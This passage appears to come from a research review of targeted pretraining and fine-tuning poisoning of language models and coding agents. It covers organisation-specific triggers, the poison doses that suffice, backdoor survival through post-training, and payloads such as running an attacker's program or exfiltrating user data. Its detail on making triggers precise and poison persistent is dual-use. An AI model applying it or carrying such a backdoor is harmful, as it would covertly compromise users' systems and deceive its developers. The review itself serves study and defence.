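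The researchers then tried five types of sign that they had left out of training. A model trained on nine other types produced vulnerable code in 97.6% of these tests, while a model trained on only three types did so in 18.5%. Neither model produced vulnerable code in the single-agent tests. More varied poisoned examples therefore seem to help a model learn the general condition, but the broader training set was also larger, and Wang and Mannby could not separate the two effects. Their prompts described a multi-agent system, and they did not test either model inside a real one.

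A model can also generalise more narrowly than an attacker expects. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a reference to one section of a technical standard as the trigger. The researchers predicted that the model would also respond to other references of the same form, and tested 42 phrases in ten categories. The results contradicted this and suggested a more literal trigger. This fits the difference between Wang and Mannby's two models, because training on a single fixed phrase does little to favour a broader rule.

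A broad trigger would help an attacker who knows only some of a target organisation's internal names. It would work only if the model already connected the unfamiliar sign to the target, so it would fail on a private project name that never appeared in any training data. The attacker would also have less control, because a model that had learned a general idea of the company might respond to its subsidiaries and customers, or to a journalist writing about it. Neither experiment used an organisation as its trigger, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

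### Recognising a writer

Models can sometimes identify a person from writing alone. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of unpublished drafts, including text from her schooldays and text in genres she had never published in.

Desai and colleagues tested whether models could identify who wrote a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

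Success depended mostly on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Fable 5.2 was right 69% of the time for Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a particular forum over the previous year, but 2% of the time for users with no recent posts there. The team also asked the model how familiar it was with each conference reviewer. It correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none of those by people it rated completely unfamiliar. An attacker might therefore be able to target a prominent researcher or official in this way, but probably not an ordinary employee who publishes nothing.

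Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. This matters because a backdoor needs to stay inactive when the model is unsure whom it is working for.

However, these were clean models answering a direct question, whereas a backdoored model would have to use the same knowledge while doing another task. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 knew only slightly, its accuracy also rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, so a trigger that depends on such faint knowledge might work only when the model reasons at length. But a backdoored model would have an easier task in one respect, because it need only decide whether the writer is one particular person. When Desai and colleagues narrowed the options by giving Fable 5.2 a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

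The content of a text often mattered as much as its style. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the others. This helps explain why disguising the style gives only partial protection. After another model paraphrased the texts to hide who wrote them, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On a separate set of private peer reviews, the same step reduced the accuracy of the two models tested from about 41% to about 15%.

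These results all concern individuals. A company's employees do not share one writing style, although they may share templates, jargon and subjects. An organisation's names and documents are probably better evidence of its identity than the way its employees write.

### When a loose trigger reaches mostly the wrong people

As noted earlier, most activations can fall outside the target even when the false activation rate is low. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match anonymous accounts to known people and gave a formula for the share of guesses that would be correct. With only one target, it simplifies. Let π be the share of sessions that belong to the target, r the share of those sessions in which the backdoor activates, and f the false activation rate, counted over everyone else's sessions. Then

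share of activations that reach the target = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a coding assistant has a million users, 500 of whom work at one bank, and each user has one session. A trigger that activates for 90% of the bank's employees and 0.5% of other users reaches 450 people at the bank and about 5,000 elsewhere, so only 8% of activations hit the target. For half to hit the target, the false activation rate would have to fall to 0.045%. In general, activations outside the target outnumber those inside it whenever f/r, the false activation rate divided by the activation rate for the target, is greater than π/(1 − π), the ratio of the target's sessions to everyone else's.

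By this measure, Schuster and colleagues' attack on GPT-2 through the training corpus was not very targeted. If its rates held in use, the target would have to make between 31% and 40% of the relevant coding decisions to receive half of the insecure suggestions. The attack could still harm the target, but most of the harm would fall on others.

Mada's result looks much better for the attacker, with no activations in 328 tests outside the Linux kernel. But a backdoor with a false activation rate of 0.9% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no activations in that many independent tests. At the bank, that rate would mean about 9,000 unintended targets. The true rate may be far lower, but an attacker would need many thousands of varied tests to be sure.

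An attacker can also make the trigger stricter, though it will then miss many of the target's sessions. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, their method could be right in 90% of its guesses by guessing only in the clearest cases. It would still identify about 9% of those who had a match. This implies a wrong guess for no more than about one in a million people without a match. The experiment included only 5,000 such people, too few to measure a rate that low, so the figure is best read as an extrapolation.

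Requiring two signs together is also stricter. If each sign appeared independently in 0.5% of other users' sessions, both would appear in only 0.0025%, or about 25 users in the bank example. Real signs are rarely independent, though. A contractor's files might contain the bank's copyright notice, module names and house style all at once.

When a company runs its own private copy of a model, almost every session belongs to the target, so even a loose trigger would reach the right people. But the trigger could still activate by mistake in other customers' copies of the same model and reveal the backdoor.

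### Do deployed models already treat organisations differently?

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reported that the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer, varied with whom the code was for. The security company ran the model's weights directly, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its own service. In the system prompt, the company stated that the code was for a particular kind of organisation, in a particular place or run by a particular group, though these details were irrelevant to the programming task.

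The researchers combined 50 tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each combination five times, giving 30,250 responses per model. Another language model scored the security of the code. This model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the rounded figures give 43%, or about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer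 in its reasoning.

The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so the difference amounts to roughly 20 extra vulnerable programs. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance. CrowdStrike's findings for several politically sensitive groups make chance alone a less likely explanation, though its post does not describe a correction for the number of comparisons. The generated code may also have mentioned the group it was for, which could have influenced the automated judge.

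Even if the difference is real, it does not show that anyone poisoned the model. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to follow them could have given it negative associations with certain names. Those associations might then have affected the code it wrote. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour changes behaviour elsewhere. The refusals fit this explanation, since they suggest that political restrictions were already affecting requests for ordinary code.

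Other accidental causes are possible. A model may have learned from web text in which a group's name appears alongside a disproportionate amount of poor code or hostile comment. Unusual details in a prompt can also distract a model from its task, and a comparison with equally unusual but politically neutral details would help to test this explanation. CrowdStrike tried a wide range of organisations, including named American companies and itself, but the significant effects it describes concern politically sensitive groups and places.

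The effect is also much smaller than that of the planted backdoors. Mada's models went from 0% to 100% when the trigger appeared, whereas DeepSeek-R1 went from 19% to 27.2%. A specific and consistent payload, such as code that always contacted the same outside server, would be much harder to explain as a side effect. But a weak effect does not rule out intent, because an attacker who wanted deniability might prefer a slight increase in common programming errors. The resulting model could behave exactly like one that had acquired the same bias by accident.

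Mada cites PoisonGPT as evidence that trojan models have already appeared in the wild. PoisonGPT was a demonstration in which a model that repeated planted falsehoods was uploaded to a public repository and looked like the genuine one. It is good evidence that such a model can get into circulation, but it was not a covert attack on a chosen organisation.

To establish intent, investigators would need evidence of how the model acquired its behaviour. Training records might contain examples that link the target to the payload, and messages or account logs might show who added them and why. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so CrowdStrike could test the model without the company's help, but weights do not record who chose the training data or why.

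## How the behaviour is learned and why later training may not remove it

An outsider who plants text in a pretraining corpus cannot control how the developer trains the model afterwards. The model has to learn the backdoor from a tiny share of the corpus, and the backdoor then has to survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on data the attacker has never seen.

### How next-token training stores a rare rule

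At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

The model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole preceding context, so the same weights can predict the payload after a trigger and an ordinary continuation without it. Training on a surprising token also changes the weights much more than training on a predictable one. If the model assigns the start of the payload a probability of one in a million, the loss on that token is about 13.8, compared with 0.7 for a token with a probability of one half. A few poisoned documents can therefore have a noticeable effect among millions that the model already predicts fairly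 well.

With a poison rate of ε, the training loss is

L = (1 − ε) × L_clean + ε × L_poison.

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the model can reduce its loss on the poisoned examples without increasing its loss on clean text. But a company's name does occur in clean text, followed by ordinary continuations, so the model must either learn a narrower condition, such as the name inside a file path, or predict clean text slightly worse.

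*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect little damage when the poison rate, ε, is small. Suppose clean training would have ended exactly at the minimum of the clean loss. Poison then shifts the weights by a distance roughly proportional to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, this small shift raises it by an amount roughly proportional to ε², which is one millionth at a poison rate of 0.1%.

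The language models that Halder and colleagues trained did not follow this rule exactly. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. The researchers attribute this to stopping training early and to the importance of rare examples in language. They used higher poison rates than attackers typically do and did not test a backdoor, so their work supports the general expectation but not a precise forecast.

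Direct measurements also show that poisoning does little damage to a model's general performance. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with command-line agents, poisoned models with four billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 1.8% of a 210-billion-token corpus with material for ten experiments at once, including two backdoors, and found minimal change in the model's overall performance. A customer who compared benchmark scores would have no reason to suspect any of these poisoned models.

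### Why clean post-training can leave the rule alone

Post-training changes weights only through the examples it contains, so it may leave the behaviour intact if none of them include the trigger. In a simplified case, one unit's activation a(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the unit adds w × a(x) to the payload's score, where w is a weight. For each training example, the gradient for w, which determines how far w moves, is proportional to a(x). Clean examples lack the trigger, so their gradient is zero and w doesn't change, however many of them the developer uses.

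In real networks, the weights that store a backdoor also serve other purposes, so training on unrelated text can disturb it. That may be why training on clean coding sessions weakened the backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted, even though those sessions never used the trigger. Clean data can also contain the trigger by accident. If it includes normal work on the target company's files, it gives the model examples that directly contradict the poisoned rule.

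Clean post-training may therefore leave a backdoor alone, weaken it or remove it, and only experiments can show which is more likely.

### From sleeper agents to poisoned pretraining

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that produced harmful text only after a cue such as a stated year, and found that later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But they produced the behaviour by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that it is unclear whether a real attacker would be able to do this between pretraining and safety training.

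Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pretraining corpus. They trained models with 604 million to seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and preferences. Three of their four attacks survived:

- A trigger that made the model write gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts. This attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.001%.
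- A trigger that made the model repeat its private instructions extracted more text, in models with more than a billion weights, than a handcrafted attack extracted from clean models.
- An attack with no trigger gave the models false beliefs or a preference for one company's products over another's.

The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. This fits the account above, since safety training consists largely of harmful requests followed by refusals, and so directly trains the behaviour that the backdoor has to change. But Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors survived similar training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex payload. The models had still kept some reaction to the trigger, since they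 often produced incoherent text when it was present.

### A backdoor that lasted until the agent was finished

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported taking the same approach with command-line agents. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave each model clean post-training as an agent, starting with fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line data, followed by preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

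The main trigger was a company's name in a file path. The payload was a command that would download a program from an outsider's server and run it. The team tested each agent 32 times on each of 995 requests containing such paths, and counted a request as a success if any attempt contained the payload. The success rate, called Pass@32, was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

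These figures are averages over three training runs. Across those runs, the smallest model's results ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% and the middle one's from 24.4% to 83.5%. Only the largest model was consistently vulnerable, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

The backdoor in the largest model was harder to detect before post-training, when Pass@32 averaged 30.2%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and success rose to 92.0%. Preference training and reinforcement learning then made almost no difference. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the backdoor.

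After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the payload on a benchmark of 300 ordinary command-line requests. Clean models never produced it either, even on requests containing the trigger, so the poison must have caused the behaviour. However, Hu and colleagues report no test that used the same kinds of request with a different company's name in the path, so their results do not show how well the poisoned models distinguished the target from a similar company. Most of the triggered requests asked for help setting something up, and a poisoned model might have associated the payload partly with that kind of task.

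The backdoor worked about as well on new file paths. After fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% on paths it had never seen. The model had evidently learned to respond to the company's name rather than to memorised paths. This generalisation is limited, because every path contained the same name and the experiment did not test other signs of the company, such as its products or email addresses.

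A second trigger, a rare string of symbols placed in material accompanying an unrelated task, was much weaker, with a pass@32 of 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% by model size. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking trigger is more dangerous. But the two tests used different tasks as well as different triggers, and the task may explain some of the difference in results. A command that downloads and runs a setup program is a plausible answer to a setup request, but an odd answer to a request to list some files.

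### Belief or imitation?

The team compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind demonstrated the behaviour in conversation transcripts, as earlier attacks had done, and the other described the rule in ordinary prose. The results given so far come from the prose descriptions. With demonstrations, the largest model's Pass@32 was only 3.2% for the company name and 0.0% for the rare string.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a model to imitate a pattern of response, which clean conversations can easily overwrite, while descriptions give it something closer to a belief. Clean post-training doesn't contradict that belief, but it does teach the model how to use its tools, and the model can then apply the belief in a format that never appeared in the poisoned documents.

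The explanation is plausible and fits other experiments in which models acted on facts they had learned from synthetic documents, but the team did not test it separately. The prose documents were more varied than the demonstrations, with 50 styles against 20, and this may have helped. The result shows that a description can affect a model's later actions, but not that the model represents the rule as a belief in any strong sense. This effect matters for defence because a filter that looks only for suspicious conversations would miss such descriptions.

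### What a Pass@32 score means

A score of 92.7% does not mean that the agent produced the payload 92.7% of the time. If every attempt had the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Solving this for a Pass@32 of 92.7% gives p = 1 − 0.073^(1/32), or about 7.9%.

In practice, p differs between requests. Once one attempt at a request has succeeded, further successes on that request do not raise Pass@32, so uneven success rates produce a lower score than equal rates with the same average. The formula assumes equal rates, and therefore gives the lowest average success rate per attempt that is consistent with the score. The true average can be much higher, and Hu and colleagues' Pass@1 results, which measure it directly, show that it was.

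| Model and trigger | Pass@32 | Lowest possible average per attempt | Measured average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, company name | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion weights, company name | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion weights, company name | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion weights, rare string | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The behaviour was also uneven. If the middle model had produced the payload in 10.9% of attempts at every request, its Pass@32 would have been about 97.5%, not 51.9%. Some of the variation was between training runs, whose averages ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%, and the rest was between requests.

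Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that an agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The per-attempt rate is easier to use for estimating harm to a particular organisation. If employees made 100 such requests a day, with one attempt at each, the largest model would produce the payload about 51 times a day. The smallest would produce it less than once a day on average, but probably at least once within a week.

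### How much poison a backdoor needs

Hu and colleagues' main dose was about 500,000 poisoned documents, a large number for an outsider to plant. At the survival rate estimated earlier for web comments, planting that many would take nearly 400 million attempts. Other research suggests that far fewer documents can be enough.

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a share of the corpus, which implied that larger corpora would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text, from six billion to 260 billion tokens, but kept the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a fixed trigger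 string.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

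A simple calculation shows when this should happen. Suppose each poisoned document adds an amount α to the strength of the backdoor, and each step of clean training removes a small fraction δ of it. If N poisoned documents are spread evenly over T steps, the final strength is about

αN × (1 − e^(−δT)) / (δT).

If clean training hardly affects the backdoor, δT is small and the backdoor's strength is about αN, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. If clean training steadily erodes the backdoor, δT is large and the strength is about αN/(δT), so it depends on the poison rate, N/T.

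Souly and colleagues' main results resemble the first case, but the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Larger models may also learn more from each example (a higher α), which could hide some of the dilution.

Research on memorisation looks more like the second case. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models of the same size memorised them less well when trained on the larger corpus, and could forget material that did not keep appearing during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk found similar forgetting. Test questions that appeared four times in their corpus raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, while 144 repetitions raised it by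 19.

These findings need not contradict Souly and colleagues, because remembering a particular passage is different from learning a rule that hundreds of documents share. Ordinary text also contains many other biographies, which may interfere with the model's memory of one, but it has nothing resembling an arbitrary trigger string.

An affiliation trigger may fall between the two. A larger web corpus will generally contain more ordinary text about the target company, and each such mention could weaken the link between the company's name and the payload. If so, the attacker would need more poisoned documents as the corpus grew. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied how often clean text mentioned the target, but it is a reason not to apply the figure of 250 directly to attacks on an organisation.

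### What the figure of 250 leaves out

Gibberish is about the easiest payload to learn because any nonsense counts, whereas an agent must produce a command exactly and in the right format. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data, and a broad disposition such as a secret loyalty may need far more. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survived post-training.

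Hu and colleagues also ran low-dose experiments that address both gaps, although each result comes from a single training run. The table shows Pass@32 after the final stage of post-training.

| Model size | Trigger | Corpus, in tokens | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
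| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Company name | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | Company name | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | Company name | 100 billion | 250 | 0.0% |

The team also tried 250 documents with the smaller models, and success was again 0.0%.

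The lowest dose with any lasting effect on the largest model was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. At that dose, the model produced the payload in 1.4% of tasks (about 14 of 1,000) and 0.07% of individual attempts. It never did so when the trigger was absent, so these were probably not false activations. But the 1.4% rate is higher than the 0.8% obtained with 20 times as many documents, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The result suggests that a trace of the backdoor can survive at this dose, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often the backdoor would work.

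The results for 50,000 documents are just as erratic. As the models and their corpora grew, success rose from 0.6% to 20.8%, then fell to 0.8%. The model that reached 20.8% did no better than 9.4% in any run at the full dose. The runs vary too much for the table to show whether this payload needs a constant number of poisoned documents.

Counting documents also obscures how much text the model saw. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, roughly 30 times the length of the planted comments behind the earlier inclusion estimate, and totalled about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents averaged only 200 tokens and totalled about 500,000. Although the totals are similar, the first set reliably produced gibberish in pretrained models, while the second produced a command in 1.4% of tests after full post-training. Payload and training stage therefore probably matter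 more than the tenfold difference in document numbers suggests.

Experiments at the scale of modern training runs have so far used more poisoned passages. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English–French models trained on two to four trillion tokens, describes harmless backdoors that switch the output language after a few Latin words. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 passages, which the models saw only once. The triggers worked in about 90% of tests on the model with 1.5 billion weights and 99% on the model with 24 billion. The backdoors survived training on trillions of clean tokens, but the number of poisoned passages per trigger was about 100 times Souly and colleagues' minimum.

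The evidence that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed share of the data, is stronger when the attacker poisons fine-tuning data, though the number is higher for making an agent take an action than for making a model output gibberish. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-weight model 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned conversations separately. The trigger was the year given in the system prompt, and the payload was an extra command that sent out the user's credentials. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but backdoors commonly took hold from about 1,000.

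A threshold between several hundred and a thousand examples would also fit Syros and colleagues' results with recorded coding sessions, although the tasks and models differed.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that chance plays a large part near the threshold. Four training runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the training loss would not have seen the difference. Clean data taught the model when not to produce the payload, though it did not prevent the model from learning it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the resulting backdoors also activated in more than 2% of conversations without the trigger.

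### Are larger models more vulnerable?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the attack worked better on larger models with both triggers. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues that also found larger models easier to poison. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach a corpus, got quite different results when they trained models on such comments.

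Researchers trained models of five sizes on text that favoured one company over a competitor and contained no trigger, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples. They measured how often each model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability. The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size, at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
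|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two largest models kept much less of the effect than the smallest, including at lower poison rates. The test used only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the overall decline is clear.

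The lack of a trigger is one possible explanation. Any comparison of products can activate such a preference, so ordinary conversations in the fine-tuning data may weaken it. A larger model may also learn more from those conversations. But the lack of a trigger can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues planted preferences of the same kind that survived fine-tuning in models of up to seven billion weights, with no clear relation to size. Those preferences included the three pairs of companies that Graf and colleagues reused.

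Repetition might also explain the decline. Graf and colleagues used only 40 different poisoned examples for each pair of companies and gave larger models more training text, so at a fixed poison rate the larger models saw each example many more times. They might have memorised the wording without learning a general preference. But the results at lower poison rates suggest that heavier repetition is not the cause. At 0.001%, the largest model saw about 520,000 poisoned tokens, a fifth of what the smallest saw at 0.1%, yet it kept only about 21% of the effect, compared with 40% for the smallest. The lack of variety could still have made the preferences fragile at every size.

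Hu and colleagues' distinction between belief and imitation explains part of the pattern. Graf and colleagues' examples were questions with biased answers, which are closer to demonstrations than to statements of a rule, and the behaviour Hu and colleagues taught through demonstrations also survived post-training poorly. But for the company-name trigger, the largest model kept more of the demonstrated behaviour than the smaller ones did (3.2%, against 0.3% and 0.0%), so imitation alone does not explain why larger models would forget more.

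The two studies also cover different model sizes, overlapping only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights. Within that range, Graf and colleagues found a slightly larger effect after fine-tuning at 1.3 billion weights than at 709 million. This held at all three poison rates, although the differences were under two points. Persistence might fall with size among very small models and rise again among larger ones, which would reconcile the two studies, but the evidence for this is thin.

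Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger models had less training data relative to their size. The smallest received about 167 tokens per weight and the largest 25, whereas Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40. It is unclear how much of the trend in Hu and colleagues' results the falling ratio explains.

Outside these two studies, the evidence on model size is mixed. Zhan and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor from their larger model than from their smaller one. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that extracted private instructions, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks.

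It is unsafe to assume that post-training will remove a backdoor from a larger model, because the one study of a company-name trigger in an agent suggests the opposite. However, that study's trend extends only to four billion weights and may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. A better test would train the same models on both triggered and untriggered behaviours, with equally varied documents for each, and measure both behaviours before and after post-training.

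Developers can gather some of this evidence by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, as Zhang and colleagues recommended. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a set of open language models, describes such a trial. The models' developers added a very small number of synthetic examples of harmless behaviours during pretraining only, so that researchers could test whether the behaviours survived realistic post-training that did not reinforce them.

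## What the model can do once triggered

Payloads differ in how much they require of the model and of the software around it.

### From slanted answers to outside code

Slanted answers are the easiest attack for a model to carry out, since any language model can write them. In *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to US government systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give the example of intelligence analysts relying on a model that consistently underestimates an adversary. They consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because an evaluator can find it by asking about sensitive topics many times. But a model that slanted its answers for only one agency would pass that test unless the evaluator's prompts resembled the agency's.

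To weaken code covertly, a model must be able to write flaws that a programmer would overlook, such as the outdated security settings that Schuster and colleagues' code completers suggested. The attacker must later find and exploit a system that runs the code, but nothing unusual has to leave the company's network when the model writes it. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding agent that adds subtle bugs only to software with signs of American origin, and rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes.

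A triggered model can also disclose text from its context, such as an operator's private instructions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a pretraining attack in which the attacker could type the trigger and read the reply. This payload works poorly with a trigger based on the user's affiliation, because the reply usually goes to one of the target's own employees rather than to the attacker.

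Another payload switches off a model's refusals. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek-R1 later trained on, letting users bypass its safety guardrails. This is one of the few reported cases from outside the laboratory, but it did not target any organisation.

Unauthorised tool use requires an agent. Agents have legitimate reasons to read files, send messages and change settings, so the payload can be an ordinary action performed at the wrong time. The payload that Hu and colleagues used, in which the agent downloads and runs an attacker's program, can do the most damage because its effects no longer depend on what the model itself can do.

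### The two conditions for exfiltration

To exfiltrate data, an agent needs access to private data and a way to send it out. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) say their attack applies to agents that store sensitive information about their users and can send requests to outside search or retrieval services. Agents that search only offline documents, or run behind strict network controls, are less exposed.

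To leak confidential files, a triggered agent generally has to be able to read them and contact outside addresses in the same session. Suppose a backdoor activates in 1,000 sessions, and the agent can read confidential files in 400 of them and contact outside addresses in 300. It could leak files in up to 300 sessions if the two groups overlap completely, and in none if they don't overlap. The count is harder to make for an agent with lasting memory, which could read a file in one session and send the contents in another.

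A chat model without tools usually meets neither condition. It sees only what the user and the operator put into the conversation, and its reply goes back to the same user. It could in principle hide a secret in the wording of ordinary text, but the secret would reach an attacker only if someone later published or forwarded that text. An agent can read the data and send it itself within seconds. A chat model can still do harm by giving the user bad advice to follow or weakened code to run.

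### Three ways to make an agent leak data

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested exfiltration through three of the supply-chain routes described earlier. First, they altered recorded sessions in a fine-tuning dataset. Second, they fine-tuned an already backdoored model on clean data. Third, they planted instructions in websites or tools, and a large model followed them while its sessions were being recorded to train a smaller model.

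The team used two standard test environments. In τ-Bench, customer-service agents use tools to handle shop orders and airline bookings. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on simulated websites. The payload was to send the customer's personal details in τ-Bench, or the user's goal in WebArena, to an outside server. Success in the table is the share of tasks in which the agent sent this data.

| Attack | Customer service: poisoned data | Customer service: success | Web: poisoned data | Web: success |
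|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | 100 samples (2.5%) | 97.1% | 454 samples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Backdoored starting model, then clean fine-tuning | 50% in the starting model | Over 90% | 25% in the starting model | 100% |
| Planted instructions in websites or tools | 200 samples (5%) | 100% | 1,242 samples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

With altered recordings, the success rate rose sharply once the number of poisoned samples passed a threshold. In customer service, 40 samples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of only 1%, but 100 gave 97.1%. In the web setting, the backdoor first appeared at 225 samples. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 for a similar payload, so the threshold evidently varies a good deal with the model, the trigger and the training method.

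The poisoned agents also completed more tasks than the models they were fine-tuned from. In the experiment with planted instructions, the completion rate rose from 22.6% to 43.8% on customer-service tasks and from 0.6% to 16.3% on web tasks. Fine-tuning on clean data brings similar gains, so a developer would see the improvement they expected and have no reason to suspect poisoning.

Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. When 5% of the customer-service data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

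Boisvert and colleagues also compared a natural-language trigger with a random-looking string of about the same length. At a poison rate of 5%, the natural trigger worked in 98.2% of web tasks and the random one in 8.4%. Hu and colleagues had found a similar difference, but they used a different task for each trigger. Boisvert and colleagues used the same tasks for both, so their result is better evidence that models learn meaningful triggers more easily. A company's name or a phrase from its documents would be a meaningful trigger, although they did not test one.

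The experiment with planted instructions provides less evidence about affiliation triggers, because the trigger was the planted text itself, which the attacker would also have to show to the finished agent. This makes the attack similar to prompt injection, but fine-tuning made the smaller models much more likely to obey the text. It worked in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks before fine-tuning, and in 100% and 91.7% afterwards.

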